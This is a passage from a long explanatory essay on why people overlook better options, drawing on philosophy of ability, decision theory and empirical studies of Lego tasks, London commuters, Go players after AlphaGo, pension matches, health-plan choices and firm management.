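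Both statements seem true, so "can" must mean something different in each. Howard-Snyder suggests that people can do something, in the sense that matters for what they ought to do, only if choosing to do it makes success very likely. She doesn't require certainty, since the tennis champion Pete Sampras could ace most opponents even though he didn't manage it every time. By this test, a weak chess player can move her pawn two squares forward but can't beat Karpov.

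Erik Carlson is less sure. In *The Oughts and Cans of Objective Consequentialism*, he doubts that people are typically unable to produce the best consequences. Andrić (2016), in *Is Objective Consequentialism Compatible with the Principle that “Ought” Implies “Can”?*, reports his example of a safe with the combination 448-961-5237. A person who doesn't know the combination can still dial that number, as she can dial any other, and by dialling it she would open the safe. Carlson points out that one could count this as being able to open it. The condition would be that there is some description of the act under which she would succeed if she tried. (If she tried a new combination every ten seconds, she might need more than 3,000 years to find the right one.)

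In this sense of "can," everyone can do far more than we normally suppose. Eric Wiland argues in *Monkeys, Typewriters, and Objective Consequentialism* (2005) that whatever a person does, there is almost certainly something else she could do with better consequences, so if objective consequentialism is true, hardly anyone ever acts rightly. According to Andrić, one of Wiland's examples is writing an article that explains how to cure AIDS, which anyone with a keyboard could do by pressing the right keys in the right order. Andrić argues against Carlson that if an ordinary person could write that article, common-sense morality would require her to, because it would do so much good. Since common-sense morality doesn't require it, Andrić concludes that she can't write it.

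Schwarz (2020), in *Ability and possibility*, accommodates both views by treating statements about ability as ambiguous. Suppose Maisy doesn't know the combination of a safe. She can open it "effectively", because she can do something that amounts to opening it, but not "transparently", which requires, roughly, that she could open it simply by deciding to. The context usually makes clear which sense people intend. When they say that Usain Bolt can run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, they mean the effective sense, since he can't finish in exactly that time simply by deciding to.

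In these terms, Armstrong could have patented a cure effectively but not transparently. An observer who takes his failure as proof of indifference has confused the two abilities. Modellers can also use the distinction to draw up a short list, by including only what the agent can do transparently.

But people can lack a transparent ability either because they lack information or because their reasoning is limited. Schwarz also describes Cyril, who can't recite the first ten digits of π, and says that he and Maisy both lack information. A perfect reasoner who knew the definition of π could work out the digits immediately, but could not work out the combination from what Maisy knows. So only Cyril's failure comes from limited reasoning. The chess player is more like Cyril, since she knows the rules and can see the whole board, although she also has to guess what Karpov will do.

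### Options as decisions

Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, asks what counts as an option. Working out what a person ought to do means finding her options and then ranking them, and he thinks philosophers have neglected the first step. Expected utility can be used to rank options but not to identify them, because one can calculate it for any statement, including that somebody discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago. That would be wonderful, but nobody can bring it about now, so it isn't an option.

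Hedden argues against the natural view that a person's options are whatever she is able to do. He attributes this view to the decision theorists Richard Jeffrey and David Lewis, though Schwarz says this is a mistake. In Hedden's counterexample, a hiker named Jane comes to a fast creek with water up to mid-thigh. She is able to cross it but seriously doubts that she can.

Suppose that reaching the other side is worth 10 to her, finding an easier crossing upstream is worth 6, and being swept away is worth −20. She thinks she has a 60% chance of getting across. The action "crossing the creek" includes reaching the other side, so it carries no chance of being swept away, and its expected utility of 10 makes it the best option. But the expected utility of deciding to cross is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2, so she should walk upstream.

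Limiting Jane's options to what she believes she can do doesn't help, because her belief might be false, and then she might have a duty to do the impossible. Limiting them to what she knows she can do doesn't help either. Imagine a twin with the same beliefs and desires who would be swept away if she tried to cross. If both were confident they could cross, only Jane would know that she could. Crossing would then be an option for Jane but not for her twin, and the twin couldn't tell that it wasn't.

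Hedden therefore proposes that a person's options at a given moment are the decisions she can make then. He draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that a person can decide to do anything unless she believes that the decision would be ineffective. If Bratman is right, the decisions she can make depend only on her mind, so Jane and her twin have the same options. One objection is that a demon might watch someone's brain and strike her down whenever she is about to make a certain decision. Hedden answers that the demands of rationality don't apply to a person whom a demon is disrupting.

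The proposal explains some missed goals that don't result from poor reasoning. In an example Hedden takes from earlier philosophers, a professor is invited to write an article for a prestigious book. The best outcome is to accept and write it, and the worst is to accept and not write it. The professor expects to procrastinate and never finish. On Bratman's view, the professor can't decide to accept and write, so the best decision available is to decline. An observer who counted accepting and writing as an option would wrongly conclude that the professor didn't much want to publish.

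However, the proposal does not deal with Cyril's kind of failure. Suppose a woman has one try at a box with a three-digit lock, and a label on the lid gives the code as 29 × 27. She can decide to dial 783 and knows that she can, and anyone with the same beliefs and desires could decide to dial it too. The right decision is among her options, along with 999 wrong ones. If she can't do the multiplication in time, her mistake comes at Hedden's second stage, where she has to rank her options. A modeller who removed 783 from her list of options would correctly predict her failure but give the wrong reason for it.

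### A thousand actions

The lock makes it possible to compare the two explanations in numbers. Say that opening the box is worth 10 to the woman and that dialling any wrong code earns a consolation prize worth 1. She then has 1,000 actions, of which one is worth 10 and the rest are worth 1. Before she thinks, she is equally likely to dial any of them. In Ortega and Braun's information-theoretic model, where a higher β means a smaller penalty for thinking, she dials the right code with probability

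e^(10β) / (e^(10β) + 999e^β) = 1 / (1 + 999e^(−9β)).

| β | Chance of the right code, all 1,000 codes on the list | Average payoff | Chance of the right code if it is struck from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.01 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1% | 1.08 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 8% | 1.74 | 0 |
| 1 | 89% | 9.01 | 0 |

If 783 is missing from her list, she never dials it, however little effort thinking takes. Even a perfect reasoner with that list always gets exactly 1, slightly less than someone who dials at random from the full list.

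When thinking takes a lot of effort, the two explanations are very hard to tell apart. If fifty people with a β of 0.25 each had one try, there would be a 62% chance that none of them opened the box. An economist who watched them all fail could reasonably model them as not having the right code on their lists. That model would fit perfectly, but its predictions would be badly wrong if something later made the sum easier for them.

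The middle of the table also shows why a list is a crude way to describe ability. At a β of 0.5, thinking about the sum raises the woman's chance of opening the box from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 12. If ability requires that trying make success very likely, she can't open it. In another note to the same paper, Howard-Snyder requires only that trying significantly increase the likelihood of success, and by that standard she can. A modeller who uses a list has to choose between these answers, because an action is either on the list or off it.

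### Where the predictions differ

An experimenter could vary the woman's situation and see whether her chance of opening the box changes. The next table compares a short list that never changes, a list she can lengthen with effort, and limited reasoning about all 1,000 codes. In the first two cases she reasons perfectly, but her list starts without 783.

| Change | Fixed short list | List that grows with effort | Full list, limited reasoning |
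|---|---|---|---|
| More time | No effect | Chance rises | Chance rises |
| A larger prize | No effect | Chance rises | Chance rises |
| She hears ten codes read out as examples, including 783 | Opens the box | Opens the box | No effect |
| Someone rules out 990 wrong codes | No effect | Little effect | Chance rises |
| A harder sum, with the same 1,000 codes | No effect | No effect | Chance falls |

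More time makes it easier for a limited reasoner to finish the sum. If a few extra minutes raised β from 0.5 to 1, her chance of success would rise from 8% to 89%. Raising the prize from 10 to 19 would have the same effect, because it doubles what she gains over a wrong code, which is equivalent to doubling β in the formula. If she instead had to choose from a fixed list that omits 783, she would fail even with a week to think and a prize of a million.

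These two changes can refute a fixed list of options, but they do little to refute the version that Armstrong's reader proposed, because someone with more time or more at stake may well spend longer trying to think of new actions. Each person's chance of success would then jump from zero to certainty when she thought of the right action. But different people would think of it at different times, so the average for a group could rise as smoothly as it does under limited reasoning.

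A hint is more informative, provided that the experimenter separates mentioning an action from recommending it. Reading out ten possible codes gives no new information to a limited reasoner who already knew that she could dial any number. For a perfect reasoner who had overlooked 783, hearing it would be enough, because she would immediately see that it was 29 × 27. Ruling out 990 wrong codes helps the limited reasoner instead. She now has ten codes to choose from, and at a β of 0.5 her chance of choosing correctly rises from 8% to 91%. Ruling out those codes doesn't help the perfect reasoner, because it only shortens her list of wrong codes.

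The clearest way to tell limited reasoning from having fewer options is to make the calculation harder. Suppose the label gives the code as 700 + 83 for one group, and as the last three digits of 29^27 for another. Both groups have the same 1,000 codes to choose from, the same prizes and one right answer. A perfect reasoner with every code on her list would open either box immediately, and one whose list lacked the right codes would open neither. Real people with a minute and no calculator would do far better with the first label.

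The information-theoretic model treats the two labels alike, just as it does early and late digits of π, unless the modeller assigns a lower β to the harder sum. Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality does better here because it accounts for how long a program takes to produce its answer on a given machine.

A defender of growing lists could answer that the relevant action is "opening the box", and that it joins the woman's list only when she has finished the sum. This fits Schwarz's idea of transparent ability and correctly predicts that she would add the action later if the sum were harder. But to say when the list grows, the modeller would need to know how long people take to do different sums, so limited reasoning would provide the whole explanation.

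The difference also matters for Salamon's trainees. Mentioning salary tables helps only a trainee who hasn't thought of them. Another trainee may have the tables but fail to work out that three extra years of training would cost her more than she would gain from the higher pay. She needs someone to go through the sums with her, and a longer list of careers might only give her more calculations to get wrong.

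## Whether better options come to mind

Psychologists have used toy bricks to test whether mentioning a better option makes people more likely to choose it. Studies of commuters, farmers and professional players of the board game Go show what people overlook when the choice matters more.

### Taking a brick away

In *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*, Adams, Converse and colleagues (2021) gave 197 passers-by at an American university a Lego building whose roof rested on a single pillar at one corner. Each could earn a dollar by making the roof hold a heavy masonry brick without crushing the figure underneath, but every piece they added cost ten cents. Propping up the other three corners would leave them with 70 cents. They could keep the whole dollar by removing the pillar, because the roof would then lie flat on the layer below.

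When the instructions mentioned only the price of adding pieces, 41% of people removed the pillar. When the experimenter also said that removing pieces was free, 61% did. Adams says in a UVA Today interview, *When It Comes to Problem-Solving, New UVA Study Finds That Less Is More*, that people in both groups knew removal was free when the researchers quizzed them. So the remark gave them no new information, and it didn't change the prize or the effort of removing a pillar. It seems to have worked by bringing removal to mind, which counts against weak desire and hidden drawbacks as explanations for the difference.

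Failing to think of the better solution explains only part of the failure, however. Without the reminder, 59% of people missed the better solution, and with it 39% still did, so the reminder helped only about a third of those who would otherwise have missed it. Some of the others may have doubted that the roof would hold, or thought 30 cents too little to bother about.

The remark might also have hinted at what the experimenter wanted. Another task dealt with this problem by asking people to list all the ways they could improve a miniature golf hole. Some of them read a reminder that they could add things or take them away. Of those who read it, 43% suggested removing something, such as the sand trap, compared with 28% of those who didn't. The reminder had no clear effect on the share who suggested adding something, although it mentioned that too. When the researchers asked for ways to make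 the hole worse, the reminder again led more people to suggest removing something, so the tendency to add doesn't depend on people thinking that more is better.

People also overlooked better options less often when they had more chance to think. In one puzzle, they had to make a pattern of coloured squares symmetrical in as few clicks as possible, which meant clearing squares from one quarter of the grid instead of filling in the other three. On their first puzzle, 49% did this, compared with 63% of people who had already tried three similar puzzles without feedback. A demanding second task made people slightly less likely to find the shorter solution.

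These results fit the idea that people think of more options when they put in more effort. They also fit resource rationality, since looking for something to add may usually work well enough to save people a longer search. Uhler, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction on additive and subtractive solution strategies*, again found that people prefer to add, in experiments with more than 1,300 participants. The preference was weaker when removing took fewer steps than adding, so people respond to how much effort a solution takes. But the Lego builders who missed the free solution gave up 30% of their pay, even though a moment's thought would have taken little effort.

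### What comes to mind first

Adams and colleagues suggest that people look for things to add because this has often worked before. In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value representation*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues propose more generally that actions come to mind if they have been good on average in the past, whether or not they suit the present situation. They think people consider the present situation carefully only when choosing among the few actions that have come to mind.

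To test this, they asked people to imagine that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, had seeds or needed a lot of chewing. Participants had 30 seconds to choose something to cook for dinner. They then listed every dish that had occurred to them, typically between two and four, including any they had immediately rejected. The researchers analysed the answers of 185 people, who rated 66% of their dishes above the middle of the scale for how much they liked them in general, but only 49% above the middle for how well the dishes suited someone who had just had surgery.

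Suppose the probability that a man thinks of a dish is proportional to how much he usually enjoys it. He rates steak at 9 and white bread at 3, and his ratings for all the dishes he knows add up to 60. Each time a dish comes to mind, there is a 15% chance that it is steak and a 5% chance that it is bread. If he thinks of a dish three times before choosing, there is an 86% chance that bread never occurs to him. Yet bread might be the best thing he could eat that evening, and he might choose it at once if somebody mentioned it.

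Consideration-set models give each option a probability of being noticed, and this account explains where the probabilities come from. It also suggests that a trainee who has never compared salaries may never think of doing so, because she has no memory of it turning out well.

Morris and colleagues used a simulation to show why it might make sense to think this way. An agent has 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. It takes one unit to work out what an action is worth in the present situation and 25 to carry it out. If the agent evaluates every action, it chooses the best one but has time to act only once. If it relies entirely on past value, it can act 41 times, but often badly. If it evaluates five actions each time, it can act 34 times. Whenever past value was an imperfect guide to the present, the agent earned most by considering between two and twelve actions.

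This is good evidence that short lists can be sensible, as resource rationality implies, but it applies best to decisions that people make often and quickly. In further simulations, considering every option became more reasonable when there were few options and each action took a long time. Salamon's trainees may have many careers to choose from, but a career lasts so long that the simulations give little support for considering only a few.

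The dinner experiment is also limited because the dinner was imaginary, so a poor choice had no consequences, and because participants had to remember what they had thought of. People may eat their favourite dishes more often, so familiarity could explain why some dishes came to mind.

### The Underground strike

Commuters make the same journey hundreds of times a year, so they have good reason and plenty of opportunity to find the best route. On 5 and 6 February 2014, a strike closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for at least part of the time, and many passengers had to find another way to work. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) studied what these passengers did when the stations reopened.

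They used records from Oyster cards, which passengers touch on a reader at the start and end of a journey. Each card has its own number, so the researchers could follow 18,113 people who travelled in the morning rush hour on every normal working day for four weeks, and on at least one day of the strike. The records show where each journey began and ended, but not where passengers changed trains.

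Of these commuters, 6,946 had used the same two stations every morning before the strike. The researchers compared those who changed this journey during the strike with those who kept to it. By 14 February, a week after normal service resumed, the share using different stations was 5.4 percentage points higher among those who had changed. Their old route was available again, so some had apparently found one they preferred.

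The size of the effect depends on who the researchers count as forced to experiment. When they instead counted everyone whose usual first or last station had closed, the difference was only 2.6 points. They trust this figure less because it misses people who normally changed trains at a closed station. But the higher figure may partly reflect that people who abandoned their usual journey during the strike were already more willing to try something new.

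Larcom and colleagues then tested whether keeping to the old route had been a sensible way to avoid the trouble of searching. After the strike, commuters who had departed from their usual journey spent about 1% less time travelling than the others. They saved an average of about 20 seconds each way, or 40 seconds a day, and that average includes the large majority who found nothing better. Using an earlier estimate of how much people dislike commuting, the researchers valued this saving at about £380 over four years. Under the standard theory of search, not experimenting would have been sensible only if trying another route for one day cost more than that.

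The valuation is generous, because 40 seconds a day comes to only about ten hours over four years. But the argument also works without putting a price on time. During the strike, these commuters' journeys took 4.5 minutes longer on average, so they lost about 18 minutes over two days of travelling both ways. A saving of 40 seconds a day makes up for this in 27 working days. If the true saving were half as large, it would take 54. Trying a new route on a normal day should also add less time than trying one during a strike.

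A defender of the rational-actor model could say that the commuters expected other routes to be worse. Larcom and colleagues also suggest that people may be too pessimistic about the alternatives. The Underground map could contribute to this pessimism by badly distorting distances. Commuters in areas that the map distorted more were generally more likely to change their journey after the strike. But they could have discovered their mistake in a single morning, and hadn't.

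This is some of the best evidence for Simon's view that people stop looking once an option is good enough, even when further search would be worthwhile. It also supports Salamon's view, although these commuters surely knew that other routes existed but had not learned how good they were. In the published abstract, which is slightly more cautious than the working paper, Larcom and colleagues write that search costs "alone" are unlikely to explain the behaviour.

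The result is also weaker evidence against the rational-actor model than it first appears. The strike led only about 1 in 20 of those who experimented to switch routes, as one would expect if most people had already found a good one. However, two crowded and chaotic days were a poor test of the alternatives, so some of those who did not switch may have rejected a route they would have liked on an ordinary morning.

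### Seaweed farmers

Seaweed farmers on Nusa Penida, in the Indonesian province of Bali, had many chances to learn from experience. They cut raw seaweed into pieces called pods and plant them at intervals along the sea floor. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Farmer Decision-Making and Technology Experimentation in Indonesia*, a crop takes 35 to 40 days, so someone who plants all year can harvest nine or ten times. Yet 86% of the farmers in the sample could not give the size of the pods they used or the size they thought best.

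*Learning Through Noticing* (Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein, 2014) explains this by supposing that people learn only about the features of their work that they choose to attend to. A farmer who thinks pod size doesn't matter doesn't keep track of it, so he can't learn from his harvests that he is wrong, however many he has.

The researchers' trials suggested that the farmers were far from using the best pod size. Access to the trial data did not change what the farmers did. They changed their methods only after the researchers gave them summaries that pointed out relationships they had been ignoring.

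To see why the data might not have been enough, suppose a farmer has a list of forty plots that differ in pod size, spacing and current, with the yield of each. To find out whether size matters, he has to group the plots by size and compare their average yields. He is unlikely to do this unless he already suspects that size matters. A perfect reasoner would learn everything in the summary from the list alone.

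A restricted action set is therefore a poor description of the farmers. They chose a pod size every time they cut up seaweed, even if they didn't think of it as a choice, and they could easily have cut larger or smaller pieces. Nor were they indifferent to better harvests, because a summary was enough to make them change. (A summary from visiting researchers may also sound like advice from experts, so some farmers may have followed it without being convinced by the numbers.)

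It is harder to say whether ignoring pod size was a sensible way to save attention. Suppose that keeping track of it for one crop costs a farmer a day's income, and that finding the right size would add a day's income to every later crop. With nine crops a year for ten years, he would gain 90 days' income. On these figures, ignoring pod size makes sense only if he thinks there is less than about a 1% chance that it matters this much.

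But the size of the pods he cuts is one of many things he could track. He might also wonder about the thickness of his ropes, the phase of the moon or the time of day when he plants, and he can't test them all. Resource rationality can explain why he ignores most of them, but it explains less well why he would ignore pod size for years, since this is one of the more obvious things to test.

### Professional Go

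Professional Go players have far more reason than farmers or commuters to look for improvements. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and other programs stronger than any human soon followed. Professionals had always wanted to win, and the rules did not change, so if they had been missing better moves, neither weak motivation nor a lack of legal moves could explain it.

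In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. They compared each move with the one that KataGo, a superhuman program, would have made in the same position. If KataGo estimates a 52% chance of winning with its own move and 49% with the player's, the player's move scores 97, which is 100 minus the three-point difference.

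Scores improved little between 1950 and 2016, and then rose sharply. The researchers also looked for the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in their records. Before 2016, this move tended to come later and later in the game, as the records grew to include more sequences. After the programs arrived, players began to depart from earlier games sooner. The next table compares the quality of these new moves with that of all other moves, allowing for differences between players and stages of the game.

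| Type of move | Quality before the programs | Quality after |
|---|---|---|
| All other moves | 0 (the baseline) | +0.60 points |
| First new move in a game | −0.61 points | +0.50 points |

A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves. If the gains of 0.6 percentage points per move simply added up, a player who improved while her opponent did not would raise her chance of winning by about 18 percentage points.

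The table also partly supports the older players' caution. Before 2016, a new move was usually worse than a player's typical move, so players had good reason to stay with familiar ones. Better new moves existed, but players had no reliable way to tell them from the bad ones. They were like the job seeker who knows that one employer in a thousand pays twice as much but can't tell which. After the programs arrived, new moves were almost as good as familiar ones.

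Shin and colleagues found evidence that memorising the programs' moves does not fully explain the players' improvement. About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21, 99% of games no longer match any earlier game, and nobody could have memorised every position that might follow. Players also replied better when their opponents departed from the program's best move. They seem to have learned something about how to judge positions they had never seen.

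The timing alone can't prove that the programs caused the improvement, and Shin and colleagues leave the question open. *Computers and chess masters* describes two other studies that provide more evidence. In one, Choi and colleagues found that the quality of moves was fairly stable until a free program came out in early 2017. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and by about two points in less than two years, and younger players improved much more than older ones. In the other, Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to such a program, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. This makes it less likely that professionals merely began to try harder, although the soldiers may also have had less time to practise.

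Even with the programs' help, people still miss many better moves. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, which covers games up to 2024, reports that no human has exceeded 3,900 on the Elo scale, which predicts how often one player will beat another. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, reached 5,185. By the standard formula, a human rated 3,900 could expect to win about one game in 1,600 against it.

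The study is strong evidence that people with a clear goal can miss better actions for decades because their reasoning is limited. It gives little support to Salamon's explanation, because professional players practise, study and compare methods far more than most people do. It fits resource rationality better, although it doesn't show that the players used their limited abilities as well as they could have.

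It also doesn't establish that the better moves had never come to mind. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* recounts that AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would make its most famous move against Lee. This estimate predicts what people would play, and some players might think of such a move and reject it. Lee said after the match that he wondered whether the moves he knew were the right ones, which sounds more like doubt about his judgment than about his imagination. Game records don't show which moves players considered and rejected, but researchers could give professionals the same positions and ask them to list every move they had considered, as Morris and colleagues did with dinners.

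## Whether people act once the better option is known

The seaweed farmers of Nusa Penida changed their methods after researchers summarised the trial results for them. If people miss a better option mainly because they don't know about it, telling them should usually be enough. Economists have tested this with pensions, health insurance and business decisions, where they can estimate how much money people are missing. Nearly everyone prefers more money to less, so weak desire is unlikely to explain why people miss it.

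### Unclaimed pension contributions

Many American employers add money to what their workers pay into a 401(k), a retirement savings account. A 40-year-old worker may have a good reason to pass this up, because she may need the money before she is 59½ and would normally pay a tax penalty for withdrawing it that early. Choi, Laibson and Madrian (2011), in *$100 Bills on the Sidewalk*, therefore studied workers over 59½ who could withdraw money for any reason without a penalty. These workers were also vested, meaning the employer's contributions were theirs to keep.

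Suppose such a worker earns $32,000 and her employer adds 50 cents for every dollar she contributes, up to 6% of her pay. She contributes $1,920, the employer adds $960, and she can then withdraw all $2,880. She owes income tax on the withdrawal, but she would also have owed tax on the $1,920 if she had taken it as salary. Before tax, she is $960 better off without having to save more, wait for retirement or risk anything in the stock market.

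At the average firm in the study, 36% of eligible workers over 59½ contributed too little to get everything their employer offered. They missed an average of 1.6% of their annual pay, or $507. Becker would look for an unseen cost, but survey answers indicated that the time and trouble of signing up didn't explain the shortfall. The workers who missed out knew much less about finance and about their own firm's plan. (Some of that ignorance may be a result of not contributing, since people who join a plan have a reason to learn about it.)

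Choi and his colleagues then used a survey to explain to workers what they were losing. Among those who completed it, contributions rose by only 0.67% of income, a change small enough to be due to chance. If the match was 50 cents on the dollar, a worker missing out on match money worth 1.6% of her pay would have to contribute another 3.2% of her pay to get the full match. Even if the 0.67% estimate is exactly right, the explanation closed only about a fifth of that gap.

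This finding counts against the view that these workers only needed to be told, but it doesn't show that they didn't want the money. Some may have skimmed the explanation or suspected a catch in an offer of free money. Others may have understood it and meant to fill in the form, but never got round to it. The survey can't distinguish between these possibilities, and a single questionnaire is a weak way to teach people about pensions.

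### Health plans that cost more whatever happens

Some people make a costly choice of health insurance even with the relevant figures in front of them. An American plan has a premium, which the employee pays whether or not she is ill, and usually a deductible, which is what she must pay toward her medical bills each year before the insurer starts paying. One plan dominates another if it leaves her at least as well off whatever happens, and better off in some cases.

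Suppose two health insurance plans cover the same doctors and treatments, and each pays all bills above the deductible. The low-deductible plan has a $1,600 premium and a $500 deductible. The high-deductible plan has a $1,000 premium and a $1,000 deductible.

| Medical bills in the year | Total cost, low deductible | Total cost, high deductible | Extra cost of the low deductible |
|---|---|---|---|
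| None | $1,600 | $1,000 | $600 |
| $300 | $1,900 | $1,300 | $600 |
| $1,000 | $2,100 | $2,000 | $100 |
| $20,000 | $2,100 | $2,000 | $100 |

The employee pays $600 more in premiums for the low-deductible plan, which saves her at most $500 on her bills. She loses at least $100 whether she is healthy or seriously ill, so neither caution nor bad health makes the plan worth buying.

*Choose to Lose* (Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor, 2017) examined the choices of 23,894 employees at an American firm that offered a menu like this. The plans differed only in their premiums and in how they divided medical bills between the employee and the insurer. Nearly every plan with a lower deductible was dominated by an otherwise identical plan with a higher one. Most employees chose a dominated plan, and their excess spending came to 24% of the premiums for the plans they chose. Employees with low incomes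 were more likely to choose a dominated plan, although they presumably needed the money most. Most employees didn't switch to a better plan the following year.

Choosing a low deductible can be reasonable, because someone with no savings may find it easier to pay an extra $50 a month than an extra $500 in January. To check this and other explanations, Bhargava and his colleagues asked people to make hypothetical choices between plans. They concluded that the main cause was a lack of understanding of health insurance, rather than an informed dislike of high deductibles or the length and complexity of the menu. People may have taken less care over the hypothetical choices because no money was at stake, but the employees had made the same kind of mistake with their own money.

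Similar plan choices exist at many other firms. Liu and Sydnor (2022), in *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans*, compared high- and low-deductible plans across many employers and estimated that the high-deductible plan was the better buy at roughly half of them, across a wide range of medical needs. The expected saving was typically more than $500 a year, often with no increase in financial risk. They suggest that this happens when employers pass on the difference in the plans' average costs to their staff. For example, if sicker employees prefer the low-deductible plan, their medical costs raise its premium without a matching improvement in cover. An employee who assumes that a more expensive plan must be better will then choose the wrong one, though the same assumption works well enough for most purchases.

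*Links Between Puzzles in Household Finance* (2024) examines how and why poor choices of health plan are linked to missed pension contributions, using records from 2014 to 2017 at a large public university and an extensive survey of employees. Studying both decisions in the same people is a good way to look for a common cause, because a quirk in an employer's pension form would not lead anyone to overpay for health insurance.

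### Frictions and mental gaps

*Frictions or Mental Gaps* (Handel and Schwartzstein, 2018) distinguishes two reasons why people don't act on information available to them. Frictions are the time, effort or money needed to find, attend to or act on the information, including what it takes to search and to switch. Mental gaps are mistaken beliefs about how things work, or failures to think of the relevant facts when they matter.

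The tenant who overpays for home insurance could face a friction or have a mental gap. If comparing companies would take her two hours, that is a friction. If she believes that all insurers charge about the same, or never thinks about insurance when the renewal letter comes, that is a mental gap. A website that compares prices in ten seconds would reduce the friction, but it wouldn't help a tenant who sees no reason to visit it.

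The health plan choices look like a mental gap, in which an employee has the facts but misses what they imply. She has two premiums and two deductibles in front of her, so she has already made most of the effort needed to find the better plan, and only a couple of subtractions remain. Wrong beliefs about her health don't explain the choice, because no belief about her health would make the dominated plan cheaper. A restricted action set doesn't describe her well either, since the better plan is on the same menu.

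The pension survey is harder to classify. It reduced a friction by giving workers information they would otherwise have had to look for, and it should also have helped close a mental gap by drawing their attention to the match. Its failure is therefore weak evidence against both explanations, at least for people whom a short explanation could have helped.

Handel and Schwartzstein complain that most research on these losses doesn't distinguish the causes. They show that most of the highly cited papers assume that only one mechanism is at work. Which mechanism it is matters for judging how well people reason, because in a model with only frictions, every mistake is a sensible way to save effort.

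### Indian textile firms

A company has more at stake than an employee choosing a health plan, and it may lose business to rivals if it makes mistakes. For *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Bloom, Eifert and colleagues gave free management advice to randomly chosen plants belonging to large Indian textile firms, and compared them with plants that didn't get the full advice. The study covered 17 firms and ran from 2008 to 2011, according to IPA's *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*.

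The consultants diagnosed the problems at every plant but helped only a randomly chosen group carry out the recommendations. According to a summary by the Innovation Growth Lab, firms that received only the diagnosis typically didn't adopt the more complex practices, such as daily quality meetings, formal production monitoring and defining who was responsible for what. In the plants that also got help, quality defects fell by about a third, inventory fell by about a sixth and output rose by an average of 9.4%. Productivity rose by about 17% in the first year.

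According to the summary, annual profits increased by about $325,000. The consultants estimated that the work would have cost a paying firm around $250,000, which the added profits would have covered in a little over nine months.

Bloom and his colleagues concluded that the firms hadn't already made these changes mainly because they lacked information. According to the NBER's digest of the study, managers often hadn't heard of the practices or didn't see how they could help. A manager who has heard of daily quality meetings but wrongly thinks they are a waste of time has a mental gap.

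But the diagnosis also gave managers information, and on its own it did little to get the complex practices adopted. Perhaps the managers didn't believe the consultants until they saw the defects fall, or perhaps they believed them but didn't know how to run such a meeting or what to do with the records. The "lack of information" in the researchers' conclusion has to include a lack of know-how as well as facts, or the diagnosis would have done more.

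The practices may also have had drawbacks that don't appear in the accounts, such as long hours for the owners. But within three years the firms that got help had opened more plants, which they would probably not have done if the new methods had made the owners miserable. Seventeen firms is a small sample, and the profit figure in particular is an estimate.

Bloom and his colleagues found that competition had not driven out badly managed firms, apparently because limits on managers' time kept production from shifting to better-run ones. This finding fits poorly with Friedman's argument that competition weeds out bad choices.

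*Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020), a follow-up by Bloom and three of the original researchers, found that nine years after the experiment the plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted. They were still clearly better managed than the comparison plants, and many of the practices had spread to other plants in the same firms, though few had spread between firms. Managers leaving and directors lacking time were among the most common reasons firms gave for dropping a practice. Some of the lapsed practices may not have been worth keeping, but where a good one ended because a single manager resigned, the firm as a whole had never learned it.

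### Fertiliser and present bias

Farmers in western Kenya fail to use fertiliser that appears to be profitable, and the problem doesn't seem to be that they don't know about it. In *Nudging Farmers to Use Fertilizer*, Duflo, Kremer and Robinson (2009) suggest that the cause is present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. A person with present bias may prefer $10 today to $12 next week, yet prefer $12 in 53 weeks to $10 in 52, although the wait between the two sums is one week in both cases. After 52 weeks, she changes her mind and wants the $10.

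In the researchers' model, buying fertiliser involves a small fixed cost, such as a trip to town. Some farmers are more impatient at some times than others and don't fully foresee this. Suppose fertiliser costs a farmer $10, the trip bothers him as much as losing another $1, and the fertiliser will add $16 to his next harvest. Just after the last harvest, he has cash and counts anything in the future at 75% of its value. At planting time, he has other uses for the money and counts the future at only 50%.

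| When he decides | What he considers | How much it seems worth to him then |
|---|---|---|
| After harvest | Buy today | 12 − 10 − 1 = $1.00 |
| After harvest | Set the $10 aside today and make the trip at planting | 12 − 10 − 0.75 = $1.25 |
| After harvest | Buy today with free delivery | 12 − 10 = $2.00 |
| At planting | Buy at full price | 8 − 10 − 1 = −$3.00 |
| At planting | Buy with free delivery | 8 − 10 = −$2.00 |
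| At planting | Buy at half price | 8 − 5 − 1 = $2.00 |

After the harvest, a farmer wants fertiliser but puts off the trip to buy it, expecting to go at planting time. By then he has become more impatient, and he spends the money on something else. Free delivery worth only $1 gets him to buy if it is offered just after the harvest, because it removes his reason for waiting. The same offer doesn't persuade him at planting time, when he would need a much larger discount.

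The experiment broadly matched this pattern. Farmers bought more fertiliser when the researchers offered free delivery for a short time just after the harvest, and later discounts had a smaller effect. When farmers could choose between price schedules, many picked one that encouraged them to buy in advance. This suggests that they had thought about fertiliser and wanted to use it, but suspected that the money would be gone by planting time.

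Learning doesn't explain the result well. According to *Nudging Farmers to Use Fertilizer*, a summary by the anti-poverty research centre J-PAL, the offer didn't lead farmers to use fertiliser in later seasons. If they had avoided it because they doubted it worked, a good crop should have persuaded them to use it again the next year. The textile plants, by contrast, kept many of their new practices after the consultants left.

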